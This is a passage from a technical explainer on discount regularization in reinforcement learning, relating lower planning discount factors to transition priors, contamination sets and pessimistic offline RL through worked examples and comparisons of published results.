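where β is near 1 if mixing is slow and near 0 if it is fast. Taking the mixing time as 1/(1 − β), lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces this minimum by 39% for a mixing time of 24, but by only 2% for a mixing time of 1.5. The bound concerns a single average rather than a table of values, and the calculation holds the variance of the averaged quantity fixed, so the figures are only a guide to the direction of the effect.

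Amit and colleagues also let the agent improve its policy. In each of five rounds, it collected trajectories of ten steps, estimated the values of its current policy with SARSA, and switched to the actions it estimated to be best. With eight trajectories per round, the average loss was 58 at a planning discount factor of 0.99 and no L2 penalty. Lowering the discount factor alone reduced the loss to 52, adding an L2 penalty alone reduced it to 50, and doing both, with a discount factor between 0.91 and 0.95, reduced it to 47.

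The 95% confidence intervals were within 2.5% of each average, so the gap between 52 and 50 could be mostly noise. The gain from combining the two methods is better evidence that they differ. If a lower discount factor did the same thing as an ordinary L2 penalty, adding one to a well-tuned version of the other would not help. The two methods also differed more in the same paper's experiments with neural networks on simulated robots.

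In all these comparisons, the researchers could find the best γp because they knew the true values. An agent cannot find it by choosing the discount factor with the smallest TD error on its own data. A lower discount factor gives the next state's uncertain estimate less influence on the target, so the error can shrink even if the estimates get no better. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *AdaGamma*, where they used a neural network to set a different discount factor in each state. When they trained it to reduce the squared TD error, the network gave all states nearly the same discount factor.

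### The value that a short horizon leaves out

A lower discount factor penalizes all value estimates, but it changes the agent's choices only if it reduces some estimates more than others. Rathnam and colleagues give an exact expression for this reduction by comparing discount regularization with the λ-return, a standard way of combining observed rewards with value estimates.

A k-step return adds up the next k discounted rewards and then uses an estimate, γᵏV, for everything after that. Longer returns depend less on estimates and more on the luck of the observed rewards. The λ-return averages the returns of all lengths, with weight (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹ on the k-step return. At λ = 2/3, the one-step return has a weight of 1/3, the two-step return 2/9, and so on. Collecting the rewards and the estimates separately gives

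λ-return = Σ (γλ)ᵏ rₖ + (1 − λ)γ Σ (γλ)ᵏ V(sₖ₊₁),

where both sums start at k = 0. If λ = γp/γ, then γλ = γp, and the sum of rewards is exactly the return that an agent planning with γp would calculate. Such an agent omits the other sum. In effect it uses a λ-return and assumes that every state where a k-step return stops is worth nothing, which is why Rathnam and colleagues call it a truncated λ-return.

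If V is the true value under γ, the full λ-return is correct on average. The bias of discount regularization is therefore the average of the omitted part:

bias = −(γ − γp) × E[ V(s₁) + γpV(s₂) + γp²V(s₃) + … ].

For the state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, every V is 10, so the bias at γp = 0.6 is −0.3 × 10/(1 − 0.6) = −7.5, which is the whole gap between 10 and 2.5. An ordinary λ-return would keep this amount as value estimates, so the two methods are similar mostly in form.

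As Rathnam and colleagues point out, the bias is largest in states from which the agent will soon reach other valuable states. In the choice between 1 now and 5 later, when waiting always succeeds, the states on the way to the 5 have values of 3.65, 4.05, 4.5 and 5 at a discount factor of 0.9. For these values, the formula gives a bias of −2.63, which reduces the value of waiting from 3.28 to 0.65. Taking the 1 leads to no further reward, so its value has no bias. The difference favors the immediate reward, an effect that counting policies could not describe.

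### Averaging every value with a constant

The bias would be harmless if it were the same for every action. Theorem 2 of Rathnam and colleagues uses this fact to restate discount regularization for an agent that chooses its own policy. Suppose that the agent plans with γ but replaces a share ε = (γ − γp)/γ of every future value with a constant, Qreg:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max ( (1 − ε) Q(s′, a′) + ε Qreg ) ].

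The theorem states that the best policy under this equation is the same as the best policy under γp, whatever the value of Qreg.

The proof moves the constant outside the maximum and the average, which leaves the ordinary Bellman equation with discount factor (1 − ε)γ = γp and an extra reward of γεQreg at every step. Because the agent receives this extra reward whatever it does, the reward cannot change which action is best. In the example ε is 1/3, so setting Qreg to 5 adds 0.9 × 1/3 × 5 = 1.5 to each reward and 1.5/(1 − 0.6) = 3.75 to every value.

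Rathnam and colleagues checked the theorem with fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly calculates target values from a dataset and fits new estimates to them. The two versions had the same loss at every ε. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show that either version is a good idea.

The theorem also shows that the penalty of Amit and colleagues works by moving value estimates closer together. The penalty pulls the estimates toward zero, but in a task that never ends, pulling them toward any other number would produce the same ranking. At ε = 1/3, a difference in value between two next states counts for only two thirds as much as it would in ordinary planning at γ.

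Rathnam and colleagues describe their theorem as comparable to Proposition 1, but the two results guarantee different things. Proposition 1 applies to each learning update, so it gives the actual estimates even if learning stops early or the algorithm never converges. It also covers policy improvement as long as the agent evaluates its policies by TD learning, since identical estimates lead to identical choices. However, it requires a specific penalty, reward scale and learning rate.

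Theorem 2 covers only the best policy once the agent has solved the equation. The two versions still assign different values, which differ by 3.75 in the example. If learning stops early and some states have received fewer updates than others, the extra reward will have raised the states' values by different amounts, and the two versions may choose different actions.

The theorem also assumes a task that never ends. Suppose instead that the task ends as soon as the agent collects either the 1 or the 5. An agent that waits then receives the extra reward at four steps, while an agent that takes the 1 never receives it. With Qreg = 1, waiting is worth 0.65 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216) = 1.30, so the agent waits. An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.6 and no extra reward takes the 1. Proposition 1 also holds for tasks that end, because its algebra still works when the next state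 is the end of the task and has a value of zero.

In a task that never ends, Qreg can be any constant, including the average value of a next state drawn from some fixed distribution. With that average, the agent plans as though, at every step, its action had probability ε of having no effect on the next state.

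## A prior belief about where actions lead

An agent that plans as though some of its actions have no effect has a belief about its environment, and the transition model is the natural place to express it. *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) expresses such a belief this way in a theorem about two planners that face the same states, actions and rewards in a task that never ends.

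- The first planner uses the transition model P and the discount factor (1 − ε)γ.
- The second planner uses γ, but in its model a state-action pair follows P only with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, the next state comes from a distribution ν that is the same for every state and action.

The two planners have the same optimal policy for any ε above 0 and any ν (Theorem 1). If ε = (γ − γp)/γ, the first planner's discount factor is γp. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.6 therefore leads to the same policy as keeping it at 0.9 and believing that, one time in three, the next state doesn't depend on the agent's current state or action. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved the special case in which ν gives every state the same probability.

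### The proof

Write V(s′) for the value of the best action in s′. The second planner solves

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ [ (1 − ε) P(s′ | s, a) + ε ν(s′) ] V(s′).

Splitting the sum in two, and using (1 − ε)γ = γp, gives

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + c + γp Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with c = γε Σ ν(s′) V(s′).

Here c is γε times the average value of a next state drawn from ν. Since ν is the same for every pair, c is too, so the planner in effect adds c to every reward. Like the extra reward from Qreg, this raises every value by the same amount, c/(1 − γp), and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. Setting c to zero gives the first planner's Bellman equation.

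The number c is well defined even though it contains V, which the planner is trying to find. The second planner's equation has exactly one solution, and that solution determines c.

Rathnam and colleagues stop at the equality of the policies. A little more algebra gives the difference in values. Let V₁ be the first planner's optimal values and V₂ the second's. Putting V₂ = V₁ + c/(1 − γp) into the definition of c and solving for c leads to

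V₂(s) = V₁(s) + (γ − γp)/(1 − γ) × Σ ν(s′) V₁(s′).

With γ = 0.9 and γp = 0.6, the fraction equals 3. An example is the choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 5 after four steps of waiting that always succeed. It has six states: the start, four states on the way to the 5, and an end state where the reward is always 0. At a discount factor of 0.6, their values are 1, 1.08, 1.8, 3, 5 and 0, which average 1.98. If ν is uniform over the six states, the second planner's values are all higher by 3 × 1.98 = 5.94. Its values are 6.94 for taking the 1 and 6.59 for waiting, compared with 1 and 0.65 for the first planner, so both planners take the 1 by the same margin of 0.35.

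The theorem establishes only that the two planners choose the same actions. Neither planner's values are useful as forecasts. Waiting is worth 3.28, but one planner values it at 0.65 and the other at 6.59.

In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, and the action has no effect on what comes next. Some researchers define this problem as an MDP with a discount factor of zero, and others as an MDP whose transition probabilities are the same for all states and actions. The theorem connects these two definitions at ε = 1, and Rathnam and colleagues point out that it extends the match to every discount factor in between.

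### Conditions

Both planners must use the same expected reward R(s, a) for each state-action pair, but the theorem allows this reward to be an estimate. The implied belief concerns only transitions, so it does not account for errors in estimated rewards. Rathnam and colleagues avoid such errors in their simulations by assuming that the agent knows the rewards.

It also matters what the agent is rewarded for. Suppose an action carries a penalty of 1 and leads to a state that gives a reward of 1.2 on arrival, so R is 0.2. If the alternative has a reward of zero, the agent should act, other things being equal. But if a third of all moves really went somewhere random, the agent would reach the rewarding state as intended only two thirds of the time, for an average reward of 0.8, which is less than the penalty. (Random moves might bring rewards too, but equally for both actions.) The theorem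 holds R at 0.2, so it does not describe this world. This case and the numbers in the next two are derived from the algebra.

The task must also never end, as with Qreg, or the extra reward can change which action is best. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) describes the same problem in algorithms that subtract the average reward from every reward to make learning easier. If a task can end, subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it best to finish as quickly as possible, and adding one makes it best to keep going.

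The theorem can still apply to a task that ends if the end is treated as a state that gives zero reward and leads back to itself, as in the six-state example. But ν must then apply in that state too, so the second planner's model must give a finished agent probability ε, at every step, of returning to the task.

If we exclude the end state from the mixing, random moves lead only to the other five states and stop when the task ends. The extra reward then tips the choice toward waiting, as it did with Qreg. With c at 1.16, the second planner values waiting at 3.17 and the immediate reward at 1. Waiting looks better because it keeps the agent in the task, where a random move might land it next to the 5.

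De Asis and colleagues' solution works here too. They subtract b from every reward except the last, from which they subtract b/(1 − γ). That is the discounted total they would subtract if the agent looped in the end state forever. They prove that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Here, the planner would add c/(1 − γp) on the final step instead of c.

Finally, the theorem covers only the best policy. For any fixed policy, the formula for V₂ holds with that policy's own values on the right-hand side, so each policy gets a different constant. The optimal policy has the highest V₁ in every state, so it ranks first for both planners, but they can rank the other policies differently. Suppose both planners start in state A and can choose only policy X or policy Y. Under γp, X is worth 1 more in A, and Y is worth 2 more in state B. The planner that uses γp picks X. If ν always leads to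 B, Y is better for the second planner by 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. The equivalence can therefore fail when planners search a limited set of policies, such as those a small neural network can represent.

### The implied prior

Theorem 1 replaces a share ε of the transition model with a fixed distribution, and so does a Dirichlet prior, whose share is α₀/(n + α₀) for n observations and α₀ pseudo-counts. Rathnam and colleagues set this equal to (γ − γp)/γ and solve for the pseudo-counts:

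α₀ = ((γ − γp)/γp) × n.

At γ = 0.9 and γp = 0.6, the implied prior is worth half as many observations as the agent has of each state-action pair. A pair that appears 90 times in the data gets 45 pseudo-counts, and a pair that appears 3 times gets 1.5. The pseudo-count rises steeply as γp falls. With ten states, 20 observations of a pair and γ = 0.99, a uniform prior gives each next state 0.2 pseudo-counts when γp is 0.9, about 2 when it is 0.5, and about 8 when it is 0.2. At γp = 0 the pseudo-count is infinite, and Rathnam and colleagues treat that case as an exception because the planner then ignores the future.

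They conclude that a lower discount factor regularizes pairs with more data more strongly. This is true of the pseudo-counts but can be misleading, because the shrinkage weight is 1/3 for every pair. Suppose waiting at the start has always led to the same next state, and ν is uniform over six states. The estimated probability of that state is (90 + 7.5)/135 = 0.72 after 90 observations and (3 + 0.25)/4.5 = 0.72 after 3.

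A prior that does not depend on the data loses weight as observations accumulate. With 10 pseudo-counts for every state-action pair, its weight is 77% after 3 observations and 10% after 90, and the corresponding estimates are 0.36 and 0.92. A lower discount factor, by contrast, gives the prior the same weight for a well-observed pair as for a barely observed one. The value penalty of Amit and colleagues has the same property, since the number of visits cancels out there too.

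Strictly speaking, a belief whose strength depends on the data is not a prior. Rathnam and colleagues call it an empirical Bayes prior, meaning one whose parameters come from the data. A statistician using empirical Bayes would normally judge how strong a common prior should be from outcomes, such as how much the transition frequencies vary between pairs. The implied prior uses only the number of observations. An agent that had seen a pair 3 times would hold a prior worth 1.5 observations, and after 87 more observations it would have to revise that prior to be worth 45.

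As a result, the prior never fades while γp stays the same. To imitate a prior with a fixed α₀, an agent with equal data on all pairs would have to raise its planning discount factor as data accumulated. Rearranging the formula gives

γp = γ × n/(n + α₀).

With α₀ = 10 and γ = 0.9, the planning discount factor γp should be 0.21 for 3 observations per state-action pair, 0.6 for 20, and 0.81 for 90. This offers another explanation for Jiang and colleagues' finding that the best planning discount factor rises with the amount of data.

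However, a fixed prior predicts a faster rise than the experiments found. In the random MDPs, the average best γp never rose above 0.65. A fixed prior that gave a best γp of 0.4 for the smallest datasets would give about 0.86 for the largest, which had ten times as much data. The formula is only a rough guide here, because the data were uneven and the agent also had to estimate the rewards. Still, the comparison suggests that no single fixed prior explains which discount factor works best.

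If every state-action pair has the same number of observations, a uniform prior of fixed strength and a lower discount factor produce the same policy, and Rathnam and colleagues confirmed this by simulation. The result undercuts a prediction in their 2021 paper, where they expected a uniform prior to suit environments in which most states connect to each other, and a lower discount factor to suit choices between goals at different distances. By their theorem, neither kind of environment can favor either method at the same ε. Any difference must come from uneven data, which gives a fixed prior more influence on some pairs than on others.

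### Why a separate discount factor for each pair is different

When the weights differ between state-action pairs, the proof fails at the step that removes c. The extra term becomes γε(s, a) Σ ν(s′) V(s′), which is larger for pairs with a larger weight, so it can change which action is best. Rathnam and colleagues note that giving each pair its own prior weight is therefore not the same as giving each pair its own discount factor.

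The two approaches can even lead to opposite choices. Suppose two actions give no immediate reward and lead to equally good states, worth 4, while the average state under ν is worth 5. The agent has observed one action 90 times and the other 3 times, and its prior has 10 pseudo-counts. With these state values held fixed, they give the following results at γ = 0.9.

| Method | Action seen 90 times | Action seen 3 times |
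|---|---|---|
| Prior with 10 pseudo-counts | 3.69 | 4.29 |
| Separate discount factors with the same weights | 3.24 | 0.83 |

The prior moves the estimated value of the rarely observed action toward the average, which in this case makes the action look better than it is. The separate discount factors move the estimate toward zero. When values are positive, they always penalize the action with less data, whether or not its outcome seems better than average. The difference between moving toward zero and toward the average disappears only when the weight is the same for all pairs.

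### Different worlds, same policy

Because ν can be any distribution, the policy does not reveal which world the agent believes in. The simplest choice is to put all of ν on the end state. Every step then has probability ε of ending the task, the end state already leads to itself, and c is zero because the end is worth nothing. Here the values agree as well as the policies. Rathnam and colleagues write this version as

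γp P = γ [ (1 − ε) P + ε × 0 ],

where the 0 stands for a table of zeros in place of transition probabilities. The probabilities in the bracket add up to 1 − ε, and the missing ε is the chance that the task ends. Unlike other choices of ν, this one needs no special treatment in a task that already has an end.

Another option is to send the agent back to the start. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) does this to turn a discounted problem into one about average reward per step. Its modified environment replaces all of the discounting with a probability 1 − γ of restarting at every step, so the expected total reward between restarts equals the discounted value from the start.

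If ν always leads back to the start, the formula for V₂ multiplies every policy's value from the start by the same factor, (1 − γp)/(1 − γ), which is 4 in the example. Policies therefore keep their order when ranked by that value, even when none of them is optimal. This avoids the problem with limited sets of policies, provided that only the value from the start matters.

The proof of nesting by Jiang and colleagues supplies a world outside Theorem 1, because its extra chance of staying put leads to a different next state from each state. To match a planner that uses γp, this chance has to be

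(1 − γp/γ)/(1 − γp),

or 0.833 in the example. The agent spends an average of six steps in each state and keeps collecting the reward for its action. After discounting at 0.9, the repeated reward is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.833) = 4 times the single one. By the time the agent moves on, discounting has reduced the weight of what follows to 0.6 relative to the reward it has just collected. All values are therefore four times those of a planner that uses 0.6, and every policy keeps its rank in every state.

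The table compares these worlds for the choice between 1 now and 5 later. The value of waiting is for an agent that acts optimally afterwards. The last column shows how many pseudo-counts a pair with 90 observations would need.

| What the agent believes can happen at each step | Probability | Value of taking the 1 | Value of waiting | Pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task ends | 0.333 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 45 |
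| The agent moves to one of the six states at random | 0.333 | 6.94 | 6.59 | 45 |
| The agent returns to the start | 0.333 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 45 |
| The agent stays where it is | 0.833 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 450 |

Taking the 1 is ahead by 0.35 in every row. The pseudo-counts differ by a factor of ten, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). So even the strength of the implied prior depends on which world we use to describe it. Next to 90 real observations, a prior worth 45 seems moderate and one worth 450 seems extreme, but an agent with either prior would act the same way.

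Some mixtures lead to a different policy. Rathnam and colleagues analyzed planning with a fixed share of random actions, the method that Arumugam and colleagues tested. If rewards depend only on the state, this amounts to mixing each action's transitions with the average over all actions available in that state. This implies a belief that where the agent goes next depends on its current state but often not on the action it chooses.

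Arumugam and colleagues suspected that random actions might simply shorten the horizon, but the waiting example shows that they don't always do so. The states on the way to the 5 offer no choice, so random actions cannot divert the agent once it has started to wait. When a third of its actions are random, a planner with a discount factor of 0.9 values a policy of waiting at 2.90 and a policy of taking the 1 at 1.38, so it waits. A planner with a discount factor of 0.6 does not.

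### When sudden endings are a good assumption

The world with sudden endings is the easiest one in the table to compare with a real environment. An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.6 when γ is 0.9 acts as if it had a one in three chance of losing all future rewards at each step. This explains why the lower discount factor helped in the risky version of the waiting example, where the real hazard, 30% per step, was close to the assumed one. In that example, taking the 1 is the right choice whenever the hazard is above about 26% per step.

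If there is no hazard, taking the 1 leaves the agent 2.28 worse off than waiting. If the hazard is one in three, waiting leaves it only 0.35 worse off than taking the 1. An agent that knew the hazard was either one in three or zero would therefore have to be at least 87% sure that it existed before taking the 1.

The hazard also has to be one that the agent's model has missed. Suppose the delayed reward is 8 instead of 5, and the agent has enough data to know that each step fails 30% of the time. Waiting is worth 8 × (0.9 × 0.7)⁴ = 1.26, so the agent should wait. If it plans with a discount factor of 0.6, it counts the hazard twice, values waiting at 8 × (0.6 × 0.7)⁴ = 0.25, and takes the immediate reward of 1.

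With enough data, an agent is very unlikely to miss a hazard this large. If one step in three ended the task, the agent would have a 30% chance of seeing no ending in 3 observations, but less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of seeing none in 90. Yet ε does not depend on n, so the planner still uses the same hazard after 90 uneventful observations.

One way to defend this is to suppose that the danger appears only after training. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that discounting can prepare a policy for real-world risks that were absent during training. Training data could not rule out such a hazard, so the agent would need some other reason to expect it.

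Fedus and colleagues note that a single discount factor matches a hazard that is constant over time and whose exact size the agent knows, which they call a strong assumption. An agent that is unsure of the hazard should discount differently, because surviving for a while is evidence that the hazard is small.

Suppose the hazard is either zero or one in three, with equal probability. The chance of surviving four steps is then 60%, and the chance of surviving ten is 51%. A known hazard of one in six gives the same chance of surviving the first step, but the chances for four and ten steps are only 48% and 16%. No single discount factor fits the uncertain hazard, because the chance of survival falls quickly at first and then levels off. Fedus and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Sozou that if an agent's belief about the hazard follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the agent should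 weight a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), which is known as hyperbolic discounting.

A real hazard usually depends on what the agent does, too. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies tasks in which an outside observer, such as a human supervisor, may stop the agent, with a probability that depends on the costs the agent has accumulated. Its method uses a discount factor that changes with those accumulated costs. Theorem 1 does not cover this case because it requires the same ε everywhere.

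Assuming a uniform hazard at every step can lead an agent to choose a short route over a safer one. Suppose it can reach a reward of 5 by a safe route of four steps or by a one-step shortcut that fails 40% of the time. At a discount factor of 0.9, the safe route is worth 3.28 and the shortcut 2.70. At 0.6, the safe route is worth 0.65 and the shortcut 1.80, so the agent takes the shortcut to avoid the hazard it assumes in the extra steps. A cautious agent would instead assume the worst about whatever its data leave uncertain, and Hu and colleagues argue that a lower discount factor can also have that effect.

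## Pessimism about the model

An agent that keeps interacting with its environment can correct its mistakes, because it will soon try any action it overrates. Many algorithms therefore add a bonus to the value of anything uncertain, which leads the agent to collect data there. An offline agent has only a fixed dataset, so it never finds out that it has overrated an action. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which reverses the bonus by subtracting a penalty wherever the data are thin. This approach is called pessimism, and Hu and colleagues argue that a lower discount factor is a form of it.

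### Why barely tested actions look good

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) use a bandit to explain the problem in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*. In a bandit, each action earns an immediate reward and the episode ends. Suppose one action earns 0.5 on average and ten others earn 0, with noise of standard deviation 1. The dataset contains 100 trials of the good action and one trial of each bad one. The good action's average will be close to 0.5, but the highest reward among the ten bad actions will typically be around 1.5. An agent that picks the action with the highest average chooses a bad one about 97% of the time.

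Each of these averages is unbiased on its own, but the agent favors actions whose averages have large positive errors, and these are mostly actions with little data. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation between the policy and the errors.

Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) at every step. In the discounted version that Hu and colleagues use, the equation is

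Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − Γ(s, a),

where P̂ is the estimated model. The penalty must be large enough to exceed the estimation error for all state-action pairs at once, with high probability. When the agent stores its values in a table, a suitable penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√n for a pair with n observations. In the bandit, a penalty of 2/√n takes 0.2 off the good action and 2 off each bad one, and the agent then errs about 10% of the time.

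Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the total penalty along the optimal policy's route. Sparse data elsewhere does not raise this bound, because the penalty keeps the agent from overrating poorly covered options. They also show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

A lower discount factor would not help in this bandit because it leaves immediate rewards unchanged. Hu and colleagues' argument is about errors in the transition model.

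### The worst model in a set

Another way to be pessimistic is to consider a whole set of models and choose the policy whose lowest value across the set is highest. In Lemma 3.4, Hu and colleagues use the set of all models of the form

(1 − ε) P̂(s′ | s, a) + ε q(s′),

where q can be any distribution over states. They state that the best policy for the worst model in this set is the best policy for P̂ with a discount factor of (1 − ε)γ, or γp.

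The worst choice of q always leads to the state with the lowest value. The pessimistic agent therefore solves

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(1 − ε) Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + γε min V.

Like the constant c earlier, the last term is the same for every state-action pair, so it cannot change which action is best. Allowing a different q for each pair makes no difference, because the worst next state is the same for every pair.

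In the choice between 1 now and 5 after four steps, the lowest-valued state is the end of the task, which is worth 0, so the constant is zero and the worst model is the world with sudden endings. With γ = 0.9 and γp = 0.6, taking the 1 in that world is worth 1.00 and waiting is worth 0.65. If the environment also had a state worth −2 under γp, the worst model would lead there instead. Both values would fall by 6, so the agent would still take the 1.

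The lemma needs a correction, although its conclusion about the policy is right. As printed, it equates the optimal value under γp, up to a constant, with the value that the pessimistic policy earns under γ in the estimated model. The appendix proves something else, namely that the policy's value in the worst model equals its value under γp plus

γε × (lowest value under γp) / (1 − γ).

In the example, this constant is zero, but in the state after the first step of waiting, the policy earns 3.65 in the estimated model under γ and 1.08 under γp. Both values are 0 in the end state, so they do not differ by the same constant in every state.

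### Contamination sets

Statisticians call a set of this kind a contamination set. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the idea to Peter Huber's work in 1965 and describes it as an adversary that can alter each transition arbitrarily with a small probability. Research on robust MDPs, where the agent plans for the worst model in a set, has reached the same result as Hu and colleagues. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that any robust MDP with a contamination set has the same optimal policy as an ordinary MDP with a discount factor of (1 − ε)γ. The paper draws a less favorable conclusion from this, that contamination sets have limited applicability. An ordinary planner could find the same policy by using the lower discount factor.

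Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, apply the equivalence to tasks where a policy must also keep certain totals above a threshold. The values themselves matter in these tasks, so an added constant could make a failing policy pass. The paper's analysis includes a fail state, and the constant disappears if that state has value zero on every measure.

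The equivalence is specific to this kind of set. A common alternative allows any model within a total variation distance of ε, which lets an adversary move up to ε of probability between next states. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 5 and another leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. With ε = 0.2 and a worst state worth 0, contamination reduces both averages from 5 to 4, so the agent remains indifferent. Under total variation, the adversary can take the full 0.2 from the gamble's better outcome, which lowers the gamble's average to 3. The certain action's value falls only to 4, so the agent prefers it, which it would not do at any discount factor without the adversary.

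*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) shows that the total variation set contains the contamination set, yet describes the larger set as less conservative. It should be more conservative, because enlarging a set of models can only lower the worst case.

### Two guarantees

Hu and colleagues claim that lowering the discount factor has two separate benefits. It can regularize a method that is already pessimistic, which they expect to matter when data are scarce or cover the environment poorly. When data are plentiful, it can also supply all the pessimism.

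Theorem 3.3 covers the first benefit. An agent that runs pessimistic value iteration with γp has, with high probability,

loss ≤ 2c Rmax/(1 − γp)² × √(Cd³ζ/N) + Rmax × (γ − γp) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γp)).

Here N is the number of transitions in the dataset, c is a constant, ζ is a logarithmic factor, and d is the number of features that describe a state-action pair. In the tabular case, d equals the number of state-action pairs. The last term is the horizon term from the bound of Jiang and colleagues.

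The new element is the coverage coefficient C, which for a table is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. If the policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, C is at least 10. If the pair is missing from the data, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Jiang and colleagues assumed equal data on every pair, but C depends only on the pairs that the optimal policy uses.

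If C and ζ are fixed, the bound is smallest when the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γp), is proportional to √(N/C), up to the horizon of the task. Below that limit, four times as much data or four times better coverage doubles the best effective horizon.

Theorem 3.5 concerns a lower discount factor with no other pessimism. It sets ε = c₁√(dζ/N) and concludes that

loss ≤ c₃ Rmax/(1 − γ)² × √(Cd²ζ/N),

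with a slightly different coverage coefficient and a larger logarithmic factor. There is no separate horizon term, because γp approaches γ as data accumulate.

The proof assumes that the set of models contains the true environment. A policy's lowest value across the set is then a lower bound on its true value. The agent picks the policy with the highest lower bound, so its loss is at most the difference between the optimal policy's true value and the optimal policy's lower bound. Good data along the optimal policy's path keep this difference small.

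In the risky version of the waiting example, each step fails 30% of the time. Suppose the data contain only successes. The set with ε = 1/3 includes every model that keeps at least two thirds of the estimated success probability, so it includes the true 70%. The lower bound on the value of waiting is 0.65, and the true value is 0.79. In the safe environment, the same argument only bounds the loss at 3.28 − 0.65 = 2.63, and the agent actually loses 2.28.

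However, the appendix proves Theorem 3.5 for an algorithm that gives each state-action pair its own reduction e(s, a), not for a single lower discount factor. The algorithm requires only that these reductions average at most ε over the data. The differences are large, although Hu and colleagues call them technical. With ε = 0.05, a pair that supplies half of the data can have a reduction of at most 0.1. A pair that supplies 5% or less can have a reduction of 1, which makes the agent ignore everything that follows it. The algorithm can therefore be most cautious about the pairs with the least data.

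A single ε for all state-action pairs must be large enough to cover the error in the worst estimate. If an outcome has a probability of one half and its pair has been tried only three times, there is a one in eight chance that every trial produced that outcome. The estimated probability is then 1, and ε must be at least 0.5 for the set to include the true value. An ε based on the total amount of data can easily be too small for a pair with so few observations.

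The required ε also grows when some transitions are rare. In the proof, it is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero transition probability, or to the smallest gap between 1 and a transition probability below 1, if that is smaller. If this number falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the agent needs about 100 times as much data for the same ε.

### An experiment with random environments

Hu and colleagues looked for both benefits in random MDPs with 900 states in a 30×30 grid and ten actions per state. The evaluation discount factor was 0.95. They removed a random share of the state-action pairs to imitate gaps in a dataset and averaged the results over 100 environments.

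To test regularization on top of pessimism, they imitated BCQ, an offline method that considers only actions that are likely under a model of the data. They removed half of the pairs, then made the imitated model wrongly allow some of the removed pairs, equal in number to 4% to 12% of those that remained. Lowering the discount factor reduced the error in value estimates, and the best discount factor fell as the model allowed more pairs by mistake.

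To test pessimism alone, they ran ordinary Q-learning, which considers every action, and removed between 50% and 90% of the pairs. A lower discount factor again reduced the error, and the benefit was greatest when the most pairs were missing. This fits the idea that unsupported actions cause overvaluation, but fits less well with the claim that a lower discount factor works on its own when data are plentiful and cover the environment well.

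The experiment measured the largest error in the value estimates for pairs in the data, compared with the true optimal values, but not how much reward the resulting policies earned. If every estimate were 20% too high, shrinking them all by the same proportion would reduce the error without changing any choices. Hu and colleagues measured rewards on the D4RL benchmarks, where a lower discount factor helped ordinary algorithms, but they still did not match the best offline methods.

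### An average belief or a worst case

Rathnam et al. and Hu et al. in effect prove the same theorem, in which another distribution replaces a share ε of every transition. Rathnam et al. treat that distribution as an average belief about the environment, while Hu et al. treat it as the worst case in a set.

The policy cannot show which description is right. It is consistent with optimism as well as pessimism, because the proof also works if the replaced share leads to the state with the highest value. The table gives the values in the waiting example for γ = 0.9 and ε = 1/3.

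| Where the replaced share leads | Value of taking the 1 | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest-valued state (worst case) | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| A state chosen uniformly at random (average belief) | 6.94 | 6.59 |
| The highest-valued state (best case) | 16.00 | 15.65 |

An agent that plans for the most favorable model in the set also takes the 1. So the lemma shows that a lower discount factor is compatible with pessimism, but the choices it produces are no more pessimistic than optimistic.

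The descriptions do matter if someone uses the values to make a decision. Suppose the agent could earn a guaranteed 2 by declining the task. It should decline if it judges the task by the worst case, but not if it judges by the average belief.

The worst-case rule and the fixed prior also raise γp at different rates as data accumulate. Under Theorem 3.5, ε falls roughly as 1/√N, which is slower than under a prior with a fixed number of pseudo-counts. If γp starts at 0.4 with γ = 0.99, ten times as much data raises it to about 0.80 under the worst-case rule and 0.86 under the fixed prior. Both are well above the values Jiang and colleagues found in random MDPs, which were at most 0.65.

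Planning for the average and planning for the worst case generally lead to different behavior. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* with a two-action bandit that lasts 100 steps. The dataset covers only one action, which pays off half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chooses the known action. An agent that maximizes its average return over the plausible models tries the unknown action and keeps it if it turns out better, because it loses only a little if the action is worse and gains a lot if it is better. Lowering the discount factor doesn't change the choice of an agent that plans with one estimated model, because both actions lead back to the same state.

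### Penalties that depend on the data

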